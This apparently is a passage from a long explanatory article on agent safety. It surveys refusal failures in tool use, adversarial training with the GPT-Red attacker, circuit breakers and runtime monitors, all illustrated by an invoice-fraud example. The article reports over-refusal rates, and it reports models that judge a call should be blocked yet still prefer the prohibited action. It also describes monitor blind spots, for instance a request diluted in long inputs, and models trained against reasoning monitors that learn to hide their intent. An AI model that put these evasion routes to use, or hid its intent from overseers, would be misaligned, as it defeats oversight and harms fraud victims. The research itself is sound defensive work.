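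Rodríguez and colleagues used the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests but interpreted it as the model's estimate of how harmful a request is. A direction they derived from chat still ranked harmful tool requests above harmless ones 76% to 91% of the time. In chat, most models refused even requests with low estimates, but with tools they tended to refuse only above a much higher threshold. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest estimates, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

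They also found that adding tools shifted the models' internal state about as much along random directions as along the harm direction. The weaker signal that Gupta and colleagues measured may therefore reflect a general change rather than a specific loss of the refusal. In either case, strengthening one direction won't close the gap. If the models still recognise that a request is harmful, a developer's main task is to make that recognition affect whether they call the tool, since more training to recognise harm may add little.

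Refusals with tools were also easier to break than refusals in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused in both settings and applied an automated attack that alters the input step by step. Within 40 steps, the attack broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and none of its refusals in chat. The Gemma 4 models were much more resistant, losing 20% to 25% of their refusals with tools.

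### When a verdict doesn't control the action

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave models scenarios in which a proposed tool call would work but would break a stated workplace policy, such as one on consent or approval. They asked each model whether to "allow" or "block" the call, and separately measured which of several next actions it preferred. In 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly answered "block" but preferred the prohibited action in 16, Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B did so in all 60.

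These scenarios involve company rules instead of malicious users, and the researchers compared the probabilities of listed actions without letting the model carry any out. The counts therefore aren't an estimate of how often an agent would commit fraud, but they show that a model's correct judgement about an action may have little influence on whether it prefers it.

To measure that influence, Chen and colleagues pushed the verdict strongly towards "block" by altering the models' internal state. At a standard strength, this alteration moved the preferred action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as one derived from the action itself. But putting a "block" verdict into the prompt as text shifted the action strongly in all three models.

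That result gives some reason for optimism about deliberative alignment. A reasoning model writes down its conclusion before it acts, and that text becomes part of the input for the next step. But the evidence is indirect, because Chen and colleagues didn't train the models to reason over a policy. Rodríguez and colleagues disabled reasoning modes where they could, and Gupta and colleagues ran their tests without them. Both sets of figures may therefore overstate the gap for an agent that reasons before each call.

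### Training on tool calls

Refusal training can reduce harmful tool calls even when the training data contains no tool calls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. They tested the models on 296 other harmful requests.

The rate of harmful tool calls fell by 19.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 61.5 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. After training, all three still called the tool on about 95% to 99% of harmless requests but, judging by their starting rates, also on roughly 51%, 30% and 28% of harmful ones, respectively.

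The other four models fared worse. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its call rate on harmless requests fell from 100% to 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls. A low rate of harmful calls would mean little if the model could no longer use the tool properly. The harmless training examples contained no tool calls either, so the training may have taught some models to answer everything in prose. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, and a different random seed could change the results.

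A developer could instead train on trajectories. It might take a trajectory from the invoice fraud, cut it at the point where the agent opens the list of firms, and train the model to end its turn there with a refusal and no tool call. If the refusal came only at the fifth letter, the example could teach the model to send the first four. The developer would also add a trajectory in which the agent uses the same tools to send a genuine notice, so that the model still helps honest suppliers.

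*ToolSafety*, which Xie and colleagues published in 2025, supplies training examples for direct, indirect and multi-step risks in tool use. Nawal and colleagues call for a comparison of training on written refusals, on the decision to call a tool, and on both. The comparison would use equal budgets and a broader test of legitimate work. Their own pilot shows why testing legitimate work is essential, since three of the seven models became unusable as agents.

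### How current models perform

The models in these studies are mostly small, and several are old. Developers' own tests cover the models that people can actually hire for office work or programming, though outsiders can't usually rerun them. Anthropic gives Claude Code 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, and 61 sensitive requests that its policy permits, such as scanning a network or testing a website for vulnerabilities. It runs each one ten times. The results in the Sonnet 5 system card are:

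| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 89.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |

Anthropic ran these tests with Claude Code's standard instructions but without the classifiers and other safeguards that may be in place in production. The figures therefore cover only the model's own refusals and exclude anything a monitor might also block.

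From Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, the share of malicious requests that the model failed to refuse fell by about two-thirds, from 23.4% to 7.6%. The share of permitted requests that it failed to complete rose from 2.7% to 8.4%. Anthropic describes this increase in over-refusal as slight, and with only 61 prompts, it is equivalent to between three and four more prompts failing every time. But its effect in practice depends on how many requests are malicious. If 100 of every 10,000 sensitive security requests were malicious, then at these rates the change would stop about 16 more malicious requests and turn away about 560 more legitimate ones.

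Mythos 5 avoided much of this trade-off. Its refusal rate for malicious requests was only two percentage points lower than Sonnet 5's, and it completed nearly all of the permitted requests. Greater capability may help a model distinguish the two kinds of request, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos Preview is also highly capable and completed the fewest permitted requests in the table.

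Sonnet 5's improvement in coding didn't extend to operating a computer. Anthropic tested this with 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale, again without production safeguards. Sonnet 5 refused 84.7% of them and Sonnet 4.6 refused 84.8%. Mythos Preview did best with 93.8%, but the test has no harmless tasks, so some of its lead could come from a general tendency to refuse. Its low completion rate on permitted coding requests makes this plausible.

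Refusals were far more reliable when the whole assignment was plainly malicious. Anthropic also asked models to run influence campaigns on simulated social media, for instance to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. The fully trained models refused essentially from the first turn. To measure how well Sonnet 5 could run such a campaign, Anthropic had to use a version with less safety training, which completed about half the steps in the voting scenario.

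Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, which is newer than Sonnet 5, blocks less work needlessly than Fable 5.1 did, with no weakening of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, 2026). Fable models' safeguards include classifiers outside the model, so we can't tell from this claim whether the model itself has become better at telling malicious work from legitimate work.

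## Hardening refusals with adversarial fine-tuning

A model that reliably refuses plainly worded harmful requests may still comply with jailbreaks. On OpenAI's cybersecurity test based on production chats, GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, behaved safely 98.3% of the time. But it refused only 59% of the cybersecurity prompts that attacker models had written to get past refusals. Developers use adversarial fine-tuning to reduce such failures. They search for inputs that get past the model's refusals, then train the model to refuse those inputs too.

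### A contest between attacker and model

Researchers write the method as a min-max problem, in which an attacker pushes a quantity up and training pushes it down:

min over θ of { mean over x of [ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, refusal) ] + λ × mean over z of L(θ; z, good answer) }

- θ is the model's weights, which training can change.
- x is a harmful request, such as the blunt version of the invoice fraud, and δ is the attacker's change to it. The attacker has to choose from a permitted set of changes, such as those that keep the harmful goal.
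- L is the same loss as in ordinary refusal training, −log p, so it is high when the model is unlikely to refuse a harmful request.
- "Max over δ" means that the attacker looks for the change that makes this loss as high as possible.
- z is an ordinary request with a good answer, and λ sets how much the loss on ordinary work counts. As in ordinary refusal training, this term discourages blanket refusal.
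- "Min over θ" means that training adjusts the weights to lower the total.

Suppose the model refuses the blunt request 98% of the time, for a loss of about 0.02. If the attacker finds a version that the model refuses only 5% of the time, the loss on that version is about 3.0, or 150 times as high. Ordinary refusal training on the blunt request would barely change the model, while adversarial fine-tuning focuses on the version that gets past the refusal.

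An attack that lowers the probability of refusal might make the model write nonsense rather than anything harmful, so some versions of the method have the attacker aim for a particular harmful answer.

No program can solve the inner problem exactly, because there are far too many possible texts to check. The attacker finds some inputs that work but can't show that they are the worst ones. A low loss at the end of training therefore means only that the model resists the attacks this attacker found, and a better attacker might still find others that work.

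### One round of training

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trains an attacker model and several defender models against each other. GPT-Red is the attacker. Most of its training concerns prompt injection, but OpenAI also trains it to find jailbreaks. Applied to the invoice fraud, a round of jailbreak training might go like this:

1. The training program picks a conversation, a harmful goal and a defender. The goal here is to get the defender to write the forty letters.
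2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the reply and revises the draft. It can repeat this many times before it submits a final version. The program discards the trial runs.
3. The program checks that the submission follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The defender responds to the final attack, and a grader scores how close the response comes to the most harmful answer possible.
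5. Reinforcement learning updates both models. GPT-Red gains from a high harm score and the defender from a low one, which it can get by refusing or by giving only safe help.

The rules in the third step stop GPT-Red from earning rewards for attacks that wouldn't matter. One rule rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly write. Another rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

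In smaller experiments on prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust when they trained against attackers that kept learning, rather than attackers whose weights stayed fixed. The learning attacker's success rate rose and fell during training, as the defender learned to resist one kind of attack and the attacker switched to another.

When GPT-Red trained against a single defender, it often converged on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained it against many models with different weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on another, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to target each model's particular weaknesses.

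### Attacking internal activity

Searching for attacks in text takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to try one wording after another. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, an early adversarial training method for language models that uses such a search, needed about 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training on the same small model. The paper proposes an alternative that needs less computation.

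The researchers' attacker alters the numbers that the model's layers use to represent the text, rather than the text itself. These numbers vary continuously, so a program can calculate which small change would make a chosen harmful answer more likely. The researchers altered four evenly spaced layers and capped the size of the changes. They then trained the model to prefer a refusal even with the changes in place. They hope that many different jailbreaks lead to similar internal states, so that resistance to those states also protects against untried wordings.

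Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack. The most successful of the six worked 48.8% of the time on the original model, 14.3% after refusal training and 6.8% after the full adversarial training. Some of the gain may have come from a second technique in the full training, which attacked the numbers that represent the input words. The true success rates are probably lower, since the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic grader counted were false positives.

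The full method took nine times as much computation as refusal training. It slightly reduced the model's general ability, lowering its score on a broad knowledge test from 63.9% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The researchers managed to jailbreak the model by hand, but found it relatively hard to do.

### Training harmful states to break off

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models without searching for attacks. They reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, however the jailbreak works. If training disrupts those states, the model should fail partway through the answer even if it does not refuse.

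The method uses two sets of examples and a frozen copy of the original model. On harmful answers, a "rerouting" loss measures how similar the model's internal states are to those of the copy. Training lowers the similarity towards zero, so the states that once led to a harmful answer now lead to nonsense or a refusal. On ordinary conversations, a "retain" loss penalises any departure from the copy. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses.

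Zou and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The adversarially trained version used R2D2:

| | Refusal training | Adversarial training on text | Circuit breakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful compliance under the attack that R2D2 trains on | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Harmful compliance under the attack that worked best against R2D2 | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
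| Average harmful compliance over ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Quality of ordinary conversation, out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

Adversarial training on text worked best against the attack used in training, but gave little protection against one of the others. The resulting model, R2D2, was also much worse at conversation. Apart from this training, it had received only supervised fine-tuning, so the adversarial training may not explain the whole drop.

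Zou and colleagues also applied circuit breakers to agents and reported considerably fewer harmful actions under attack. The method should work best when the action itself looks harmful. In the invoice fraud, the tool call that sends a polite letter about new bank details is nearly identical to one an honest supplier would make. The model may therefore never enter a state that training has linked to harm, and the circuit breaker would not trigger.

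Good results against automated, single-message attacks poorly predicted how well these defences would hold up against people. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) acknowledged that recent defences had made models much more robust, but its human testers still produced 537 multi-turn jailbreaks, containing 2,912 prompts in total, an average of between five and six each. Training a defence only on single messages may never expose it to a state that builds up over several turns.

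### GPT-Red and the return to text

OpenAI's current approach again uses text attacks, but with a far stronger attacker. Wallace and colleagues argue that collections of attacks from human testers or simpler programs are too small. Citing 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, they say that a model soon learns the specific patterns in such a collection and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. A trained attacker can keep producing new attacks.

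OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. OpenAI's post *GPT-Red* (2026) compares the system with human testers on prompt injection scenarios that it hadn't trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Some of its lead came from being able to test draft attacks on the target first, since access to the target also greatly improved the results of an ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, because the training that makes it useful also makes it good at attacking other people's systems.

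To train GPT-5.6, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked. It trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some datasets and the whole field of agentic programming. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test, so what it learned from weak attacks carried over only partly to stronger and unfamiliar ones.

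These figures cover attacks by outsiders who plant instructions, not by dishonest users. An agent that meets a planted instruction can ignore it and finish the user's task, and OpenAI rewards defenders for doing both. When the user is the attacker, the model has to decline some or all of the task, so training can more easily teach it to refuse too much.

### How Astra performs against jailbreaks

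OpenAI reports two kinds of jailbreak test for Astra. The first uses a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, such as GPT-Red, that were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. The table shows the share of prompts that each model refused. OpenAI doesn't break the results down by attacker, so the last column gives the lowest refusal rate Astra could have had on the held-out attacker's prompts, calculated by assuming that all of its failures were on those prompts.

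| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Astra, minimum on held-out half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Astra therefore resists most attacks from a model it never trained against, even on the least favourable reading of the results. The comparison with the older models is less informative, because the attackers tailored their prompts to earlier GPT models and not to Astra. This partly explains the older models' low scores.

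OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's prompt injections and described it as its most robust model to date against that kind of attack, yet it refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks. Even allowing for the choice of prompts, robustness to prompt injection evidently gave little protection against dishonest users.

Astra's weakest category is cybersecurity, where a user can do harm through an agent's tool calls. Given the uncertainty in the test, its refusal rate there is between 88.4% and 94.4%.

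The second kind of test uses attackers that probe the model over several turns and change their approach based on its answers. OpenAI derived these attackers from its internal testing exercises, kept them out of training, and describes them as quite different from the attackers it trained on. For a given budget of attempts, such as ten, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which OpenAI considers promising evidence that its training generalises. I would give this result more weight than the results on fixed prompts, because adaptive attackers can respond to Astra's own weaknesses.

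### A budget of attempts

A high refusal rate on single attempts can be misleading if the user can try again. If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of resisting 100 of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of resisting all 100, it would need about a 99.99% chance of resisting each one.

Real attempts aren't independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Suppose the model fails to refuse 10% of the time on a tenth of harmful tasks and always refuses the rest. Its average failure rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each task, it will have refused every attempt on about 90% of them, because more attempts help an attacker only on tasks where the model sometimes fails.

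An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose each of the first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and each of the next 50 has a 5% chance because the attacker has learned by then which approaches look promising. The model withstands all 100 attempts only about 5% of the time (0.99^50 × 0.95^50).

A model that fails on 1% of first attempts could withstand all 100 attempts in 90%, 37% or 5% of cases. A developer can't tell which from a single-attempt score and has to measure attack success at each number of attempts.

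OpenAI gives such figures for prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, the success rates for a single attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on the provider. Someone who needs hundreds of attempts leaves hundreds of refused requests in the account's history, and the provider may close the account before any attempt succeeds. Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers face no such limit.

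### Attacks outside the training set

OpenAI doesn't expect adversarial training to remove every jailbreak. It thinks any deep learning model probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned. It aims to make these jailbreaks slow and costly to find.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI searched for such jailbreaks in the model together with its production safeguards. Attacks from earlier testing periods no longer worked, but the search found new ones that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added measures against them. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips. The testers could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers can't see. Four private testing companies also searched and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity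 criteria. These results are decent evidence that jailbreaks for Astra take a lot of effort to find, but the ones OpenAI found show that training hadn't eliminated them.

Agentic misuse may be a particular gap. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than on prompt injection. By their description, its jailbreak exercises steer a conversation towards disallowed help, while its exercises with tools mostly involve planted instructions. Neither matches the case of a dishonest user who directs an agent through a long series of tool calls. Practice in conversation may not carry over to this case, since Rodríguez and colleagues found refusals with tools easier to break than refusals in chat.

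A developer could close some of this gap by letting the attacker work over whole trajectories and grading the defender on its tool calls. Each exercise would take longer, and the grader would have to judge partial harm, such as invoices the agent prepared but didn't send.

### Over-refusal and slow repairs

Adversarial training can teach a model to refuse anything that resembles an attack. In OpenAI's biology tests, run without production safeguards, the share of unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, but the share of harmless requests refused doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, a biological risk organisation, tested both models with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%.

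The two models differ in many ways, so adversarial training may not be the cause. OpenAI also reports that, across a broader range of subjects, Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. In its post on GPT-Red, OpenAI says that training against prompt injection did not worsen results on its tests of over-refusal and general ability. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that greater robustness doesn't have to mean more refusals everywhere.

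A high score on a jailbreak test can mean that a model recognises attacks or that it refuses too readily. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small, cheap model, refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, more than the larger GPT-6 Sol's 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Fine-tuning tends to suppress a model's harmful abilities without removing them, so anyone who can download the weights may be able to train the refusals away.

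Repairs are also slow for models that only the developer can change. When someone discovers a new jailbreak after release, the developer has to collect examples, train the model on them, and check that the new version still resists old attacks and does ordinary work. OpenAI has been training successive production models on attacks from GPT-Red and its precursors, so users get the improvements when a new model comes out. A developer can update a monitor outside the model much faster, as OpenAI did when it improved an Operator monitor in one day.

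## Choosing what a runtime monitor reads and how it judges

What a runtime monitor catches depends on its design. Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by three choices: which parts of the trajectory it reads, how often it judges them, and how it turns them into a score.

Each choice affects whether a monitor would catch the invoice fraud. A monitor has to read more than the latest letter to detect the repeated account number. If it judges only finished runs, it raises the alarm after the agent has sent all forty letters. If the provider has a model check the fifth letter for harmful text, the model will probably not flag it, but it may do so if the check is whether sending that letter after the other four looks like fraud.

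Reading more and judging more often both cost money. For a monitor built on a language model, the cost per trajectory is roughly:

cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written)

Suppose a trajectory has 40 messages of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 20,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything so far at each new message reads 410,000, about 20 times as many. The provider can reduce the total by having the monitor judge only the agent's messages and skip those from users and tools.

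The main kinds of monitor make these choices differently:

| Kind | What it usually reads | How it judges | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | One tool call | Compares it with patterns and policies | Staff time to write the rules |
| Model of past runs | The run's current state or sequence of steps | Estimates risk, or looks for departures from normal runs | Collecting and checking past runs |
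| Guard model | Messages in chat format | Labels them safe or unsafe | A short model response per judgement |
| Prompted language model | Any text in the trajectory | Answers a written question | A longer model response per judgement |
| Activation probe | The agent model's internal activity | Calculates a score with a small classifier | Training, and access to the model's internals |

### Fixed rules for tool calls

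Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a firewall that checks each tool call before it runs:

1. AEGIS extracts all the text in the call, down to 32 levels of nesting, because an attacker could bury a command inside layers of data. If a call has too many layers to search fully, AEGIS treats it as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks and attempts to read password files.
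3. It applies the operator's own policies and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The agent stays paused during the review, for up to five minutes.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its creators' test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembled a known attack. AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the second or more that a language model typically takes to respond.

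The perfect score may not carry over to new attacks, because Yuan and colleagues drew the test attacks from the same documented techniques that the patterns are designed to detect. They acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants. Even for attacks of exactly these kinds, catching 48 out of 48 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

The false-positive rate also applies to each call, and agents make many calls. If false alarms were independent, an agent that made 50 harmless calls would have a 45% chance of triggering at least one. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so an agent that writes database queries might trigger them constantly while one that sorts receipts triggers none.

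The patterns wouldn't identify the invoice fraud, because the letters contain no technical attack. An operator could add a policy that holds any email about new bank details for review. That would also delay honest suppliers, and the reviewer would have to be someone other than the user.

### Learning from earlier runs

Another kind of monitor uses records of earlier runs to estimate where a run is heading, which a rule that looks at one call can't do. The developer groups the agent's possible situations into a manageable number of states and marks some of them as unsafe. The monitor then uses the records to calculate how likely a run in the current state is to reach an unsafe one. This calculation usually uses a Markov chain, in which the prediction depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there.

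In an invented example, 20% of past runs that opened a list of suppliers went on to draft notices about new bank details. Of those, 10% then sent the same account number on behalf of several unrelated suppliers, which the developer has marked as unsafe. A run that has just opened the list therefore has a 2% chance of becoming unsafe (0.2 × 0.1), and a run at the drafting stage has a 10% chance. With the alarm set at 5%, the monitor would intervene during drafting, before the agent sent anything, but nine out of ten of the runs it interrupted would have been harmless.

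The monitor is also limited by what its states record. If they don't record whose account number a letter contains, the monitor can't tell a fraudster from an honest supplier, because both pass through the same states. The approach suits driving better than fraud, because designers can list unsafe driving states, such as collisions, in advance.

Dang (2026) takes the opposite approach in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, building a firewall from verified harmless runs and treating departures from them as suspicious. It is intended for agents with structured workflows. An agent that only processes expense claims has a normal sequence of steps to compare against, but a general office agent may not. The firewall also wouldn't flag a fraudster who follows the usual steps for sending a notice.

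### Language models as monitors

Language models can judge text that no rule anticipates. One option is a guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, which takes a conversation and a list of prohibited categories and answers "safe" or "unsafe". A provider can get a finer score from the probabilities the guard gives to the two words. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.3 and "safe" has 0.6, the score is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.33. The guard writes only a few tokens, so each judgement takes little compute.

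Many guards are designed for ordinary chats, which causes problems when they monitor agents. Pramod and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 returned an error unless the messages alternated between user and assistant. Qwen3Guard accepted other formats but silently dropped the tool messages. If a provider didn't notice, its monitor would never read the results of the agent's actions. The researchers avoided this by placing tool results inside the user's turns. Newer guards are designed for agents. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes one, AgentDoG, that was trained to assess full trajectories.

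A provider can instead give a general-purpose model a written question about the trajectory. The question can be changed in minutes, whereas changing what a guard looks for means retraining it or at least rewriting its categories. But general-purpose models usually write some reasoning before their verdict, which takes time and money. *ToolSafe* (2026) argues that monitors with elaborate reasoning and verification are too slow to check every step an agent takes.

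A prompted monitor can also read the reasoning that the agent's model writes before acting. This should help if the model has recognised the misuse, for instance if a jailbreak has led it to impersonate suppliers and the plan appears in its reasoning. If the model has assumed that the polite notice is legitimate, its reasoning contains no more evidence of fraud than the notice does.

Developers can also make a model's reasoning less informative by accident. Pramod and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught it to hide its intent. Astra's written reasoning reportedly reveals less than that of earlier models, so a monitor can rely on it less.

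A monitor may not need the agent's explanations. In one check, Pramod and colleagues hid the user's stated intent and the agent's commentary in 50 harmful trajectories, leaving the tool calls. The monitor then flagged 84% of them, up from 70%. The alarm threshold had been set on harmless trajectories with nothing hidden, so some of the increase may have come from the monitor being more likely to flag any trajectory with missing text, harmful or not.

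### Reading the model's internal activity

An activation probe avoids most of the cost of running a second language model. It uses the numbers with which a layer of the agent's model represents each token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token, and averages over all the tokens:

score = average over tokens of (w · x)

Here x is the list of numbers for a token and w is the list of weights. The developer trains w on labelled examples until harmful text scores high and harmless text scores low. The model has already calculated x to respond, so the probe adds very little computation.

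In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They estimate that monitoring everything with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the prompted models used for comparison, and Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

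Averaging the token scores causes problems with long inputs. Suppose someone hides a 200-token request for an attack in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. If the request's tokens score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead makes the request easy to find, but then every token in a long harmless input is another chance for a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages.

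The table compares three of the paper's probes with a prompted model. For the rewritten attacks, a model turned each harmful request into a story that concealed it.

| Monitor | Long ordinary inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
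| Probe, highest ten-token stretch | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe solved most of the length problem even though its training examples were all short. Training a different probe on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

Kramár and colleagues' best probes are comparable to the prompted model on their overall error measure, which gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. But the prompted model missed only about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the probes did. A provider can get some of the advantages of both by running the probe on everything and the more expensive model only on uncertain cases.

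The study leaves a large gap for agents, because the researchers monitored only the model's inputs and didn't test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through a run. *Agent Safety From Within* addresses this by using the model's internal activity to detect both harmful text and unsafe tool use across a run. A company that rents its agent's model from another provider usually can't build a probe, because it has no access to the model's internals. A provider also has to train new probes for each new model, because the same pattern of internal activity won't represent the same thing in a different network.

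### Judging the action or the conversation

To compare monitors that read text, Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of 6,219 synthetic trajectories. They took existing lists of user requests and recorded attacks, and had Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, write what the agent did next and what its tools returned. The trajectories fall into four groups:

- 1,165 cover decomposition. In 582 of them, the user's harmless-looking requests add up to a harmful goal, and the other 583 are ordinary tasks.
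- 582 repeat the harmful decompositions with unrelated harmless requests mixed in.
- 2,828 contain a prompt injection, which the agent follows in 1,881 and ignores in 947.
- 1,644 are copies of harmful decompositions that end with the agent refusing.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were prompts for general models and three were guard-model set-ups. Most rate how suspicious each message is from 1 to 10, and a trajectory's overall score is its highest message score.

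Their main measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful trajectories score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 5 and 2. The harmful trajectory scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A monitor that guesses has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. AUC measures how well a monitor ranks trajectories, so the provider can calculate it without choosing a score at which to raise the alarm.

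These are the results for four monitors that all use Gemma 4:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The agent's latest message | The action in the message | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Everything so far | The overall intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Everything so far | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Quotes that another model call selects | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 0.95 | 0.99 |

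The second and third monitors read the same text and differ mainly in the question in the prompt. When Gemma rated the overall intent of the tasks, it did no better than guessing on prompt injection, because the planted instruction appears in every injection trajectory, including those where the agent ignores it. The monitor gave 63% of those harmless trajectories the maximum score. When it rated the agent's latest action, it could separate agents that obeyed the instruction from those that didn't.

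For dishonest users, the question made almost no difference to the AUC. The harmful intent in a decomposition is the user's, so it is reasonable for a monitor to look for malicious intent in the conversation. The case for judging actions is therefore strongest for a provider that wants one monitor for both threats.

More context did help against decomposition. On all nine models used for the comparison, the monitor that read everything and judged overall intent had an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the one that read only the latest message.

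Longer reasoning helped much less. Pramod and colleagues tested four further prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the instruction made the output 49 to 80 times as long and raised the AUC for decomposition by 0.01 to 0.04. With Qwen3.6, the output was 38 to 113 times as long, and the AUC fell slightly with all four prompts.

Extra reasoning can even disable a monitor without anyone noticing. Qwen3.6's default settings made it write a long preamble that used up its output allowance before it reached a score. The software recorded each missing score as the lowest possible one, and the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.50. In normal use, a provider has no labels with which to measure the AUC, but it can detect this kind of failure by counting distinct score values. The monitor produced 303 when it worked and only 10 when it didn't.

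### Guard models against general models

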